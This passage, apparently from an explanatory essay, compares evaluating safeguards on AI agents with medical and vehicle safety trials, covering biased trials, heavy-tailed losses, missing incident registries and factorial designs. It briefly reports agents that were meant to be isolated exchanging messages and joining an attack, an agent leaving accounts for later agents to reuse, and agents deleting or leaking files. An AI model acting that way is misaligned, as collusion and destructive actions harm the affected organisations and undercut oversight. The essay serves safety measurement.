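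Fleets of driverless cars have this problem too, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. Shared software can also make repairs faster, because a company can update every copy within weeks, while retraining every surgeon would take longer. But a faulty update would reach every copy too, unless the company releases it in stages.

Agents can also affect one another directly. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the Hugging Face incident, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and reused. The test's 122 runs therefore weren't independent, so a standard confidence interval for the 8% would be too narrow.

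Connections between users can also bias a randomized trial. Suppose attackers succeed 100 times a month and move to another target when a safeguard stops them. If half the customers get a new safeguard, successful attacks might go from 50 in each half to 20 in the protected half and 80 in the other. The trial would show 75% fewer successful attacks with the safeguard, even though the total was still 100.

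Vaccine trials can instead understate the benefit when they compare individuals in the same town, because vaccinated people infect fewer of their neighbours. Researchers sometimes randomize whole towns or villages for this reason. Randomizing whole organisations helps in a similar way, but attackers can still move between them. The company should therefore also check whether total harm falls once everyone has the safeguard.

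### Harm without a registry

Governments record deaths and police record many crashes, regardless of the drug or car involved. Medical researchers can use death records to find out whether patients who left a trial later died. But if an agent deletes a folder or leaks a file, the only record may be in the affected company's logs, and perhaps nobody will check them.

Existing counts of AI misbehaviour are mostly voluntary or improvised. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, in which it decides what to publish, and released six reports covering the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). CLTR, a British research group, collected nearly 700 cases from users' posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Claw Times. That count may reflect which stories people like to share as much as how often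 agents misbehave.

Even a complete count of incidents could be misleading, because a few severe cases may cause most of the damage. Take these invented losses:

| Size of loss | Incidents | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 989 | $500 | $0.49 million |
| Large | 10 | $50,000 | $0.50 million |
| Disaster | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |

A safeguard that prevented 90% of the small and large losses but missed the disaster would stop about 90% of incidents but avoid only 8% of the cost. A trial too small to include a disaster would not show this.

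A drug reaction usually harms one patient and a crash usually harms only those nearby, but an agent with access to a company's main database could destroy millions of records in one action. Since no affordable trial can measure the rate of such disasters accurately, it may be better to limit their size with separate backups and narrow permissions, which don't require an estimate of the rate.

Companies can also learn from the incidents they do find. OpenAI paused internal use of one model after several incidents and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. But tests built from past incidents may not help with a new kind of failure.

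### What agents make easier

Agents leave much better records than surgeons or drivers. A hospital can report full compliance with a checklist that its staff hardly use, but an agent's log can record every command and whether the classifier checked it. After its security alert, AISI could check all 122 runs using automated searches and expert review. But logs may not show an action's consequences outside the system, and privacy rules may limit who can read them.

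Another advantage is that a developer can save an agent's session and continue it many times in a sandbox. For example, running 20 continuations with a safeguard and 20 without it would give a direct estimate of its effect in that situation. The estimate becomes less reliable as the continuations diverge from the original session, because the sandbox has to simulate the replies of outside services and people.

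Random assignment is also easy, since software can do it at the start of each session. A company could test three optional safeguards at once by switching each on or off at random, which gives eight combinations. Across 80,000 sessions, each safeguard would be on in about 40,000 and off in about 40,000. Three separate trials of that size would need 240,000 sessions. Medical researchers also use this design, called a factorial trial, but each extra treatment brings more side effects, staff work and consent forms.

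The reduction in the number of sessions needed is smaller if the safeguards overlap. An action classifier might prevent many losses in sessions without automatic backups but few in sessions with them, so its average effect would not match its effect in either group. The company could estimate the two effects separately, but each estimate would use only half of the sessions.
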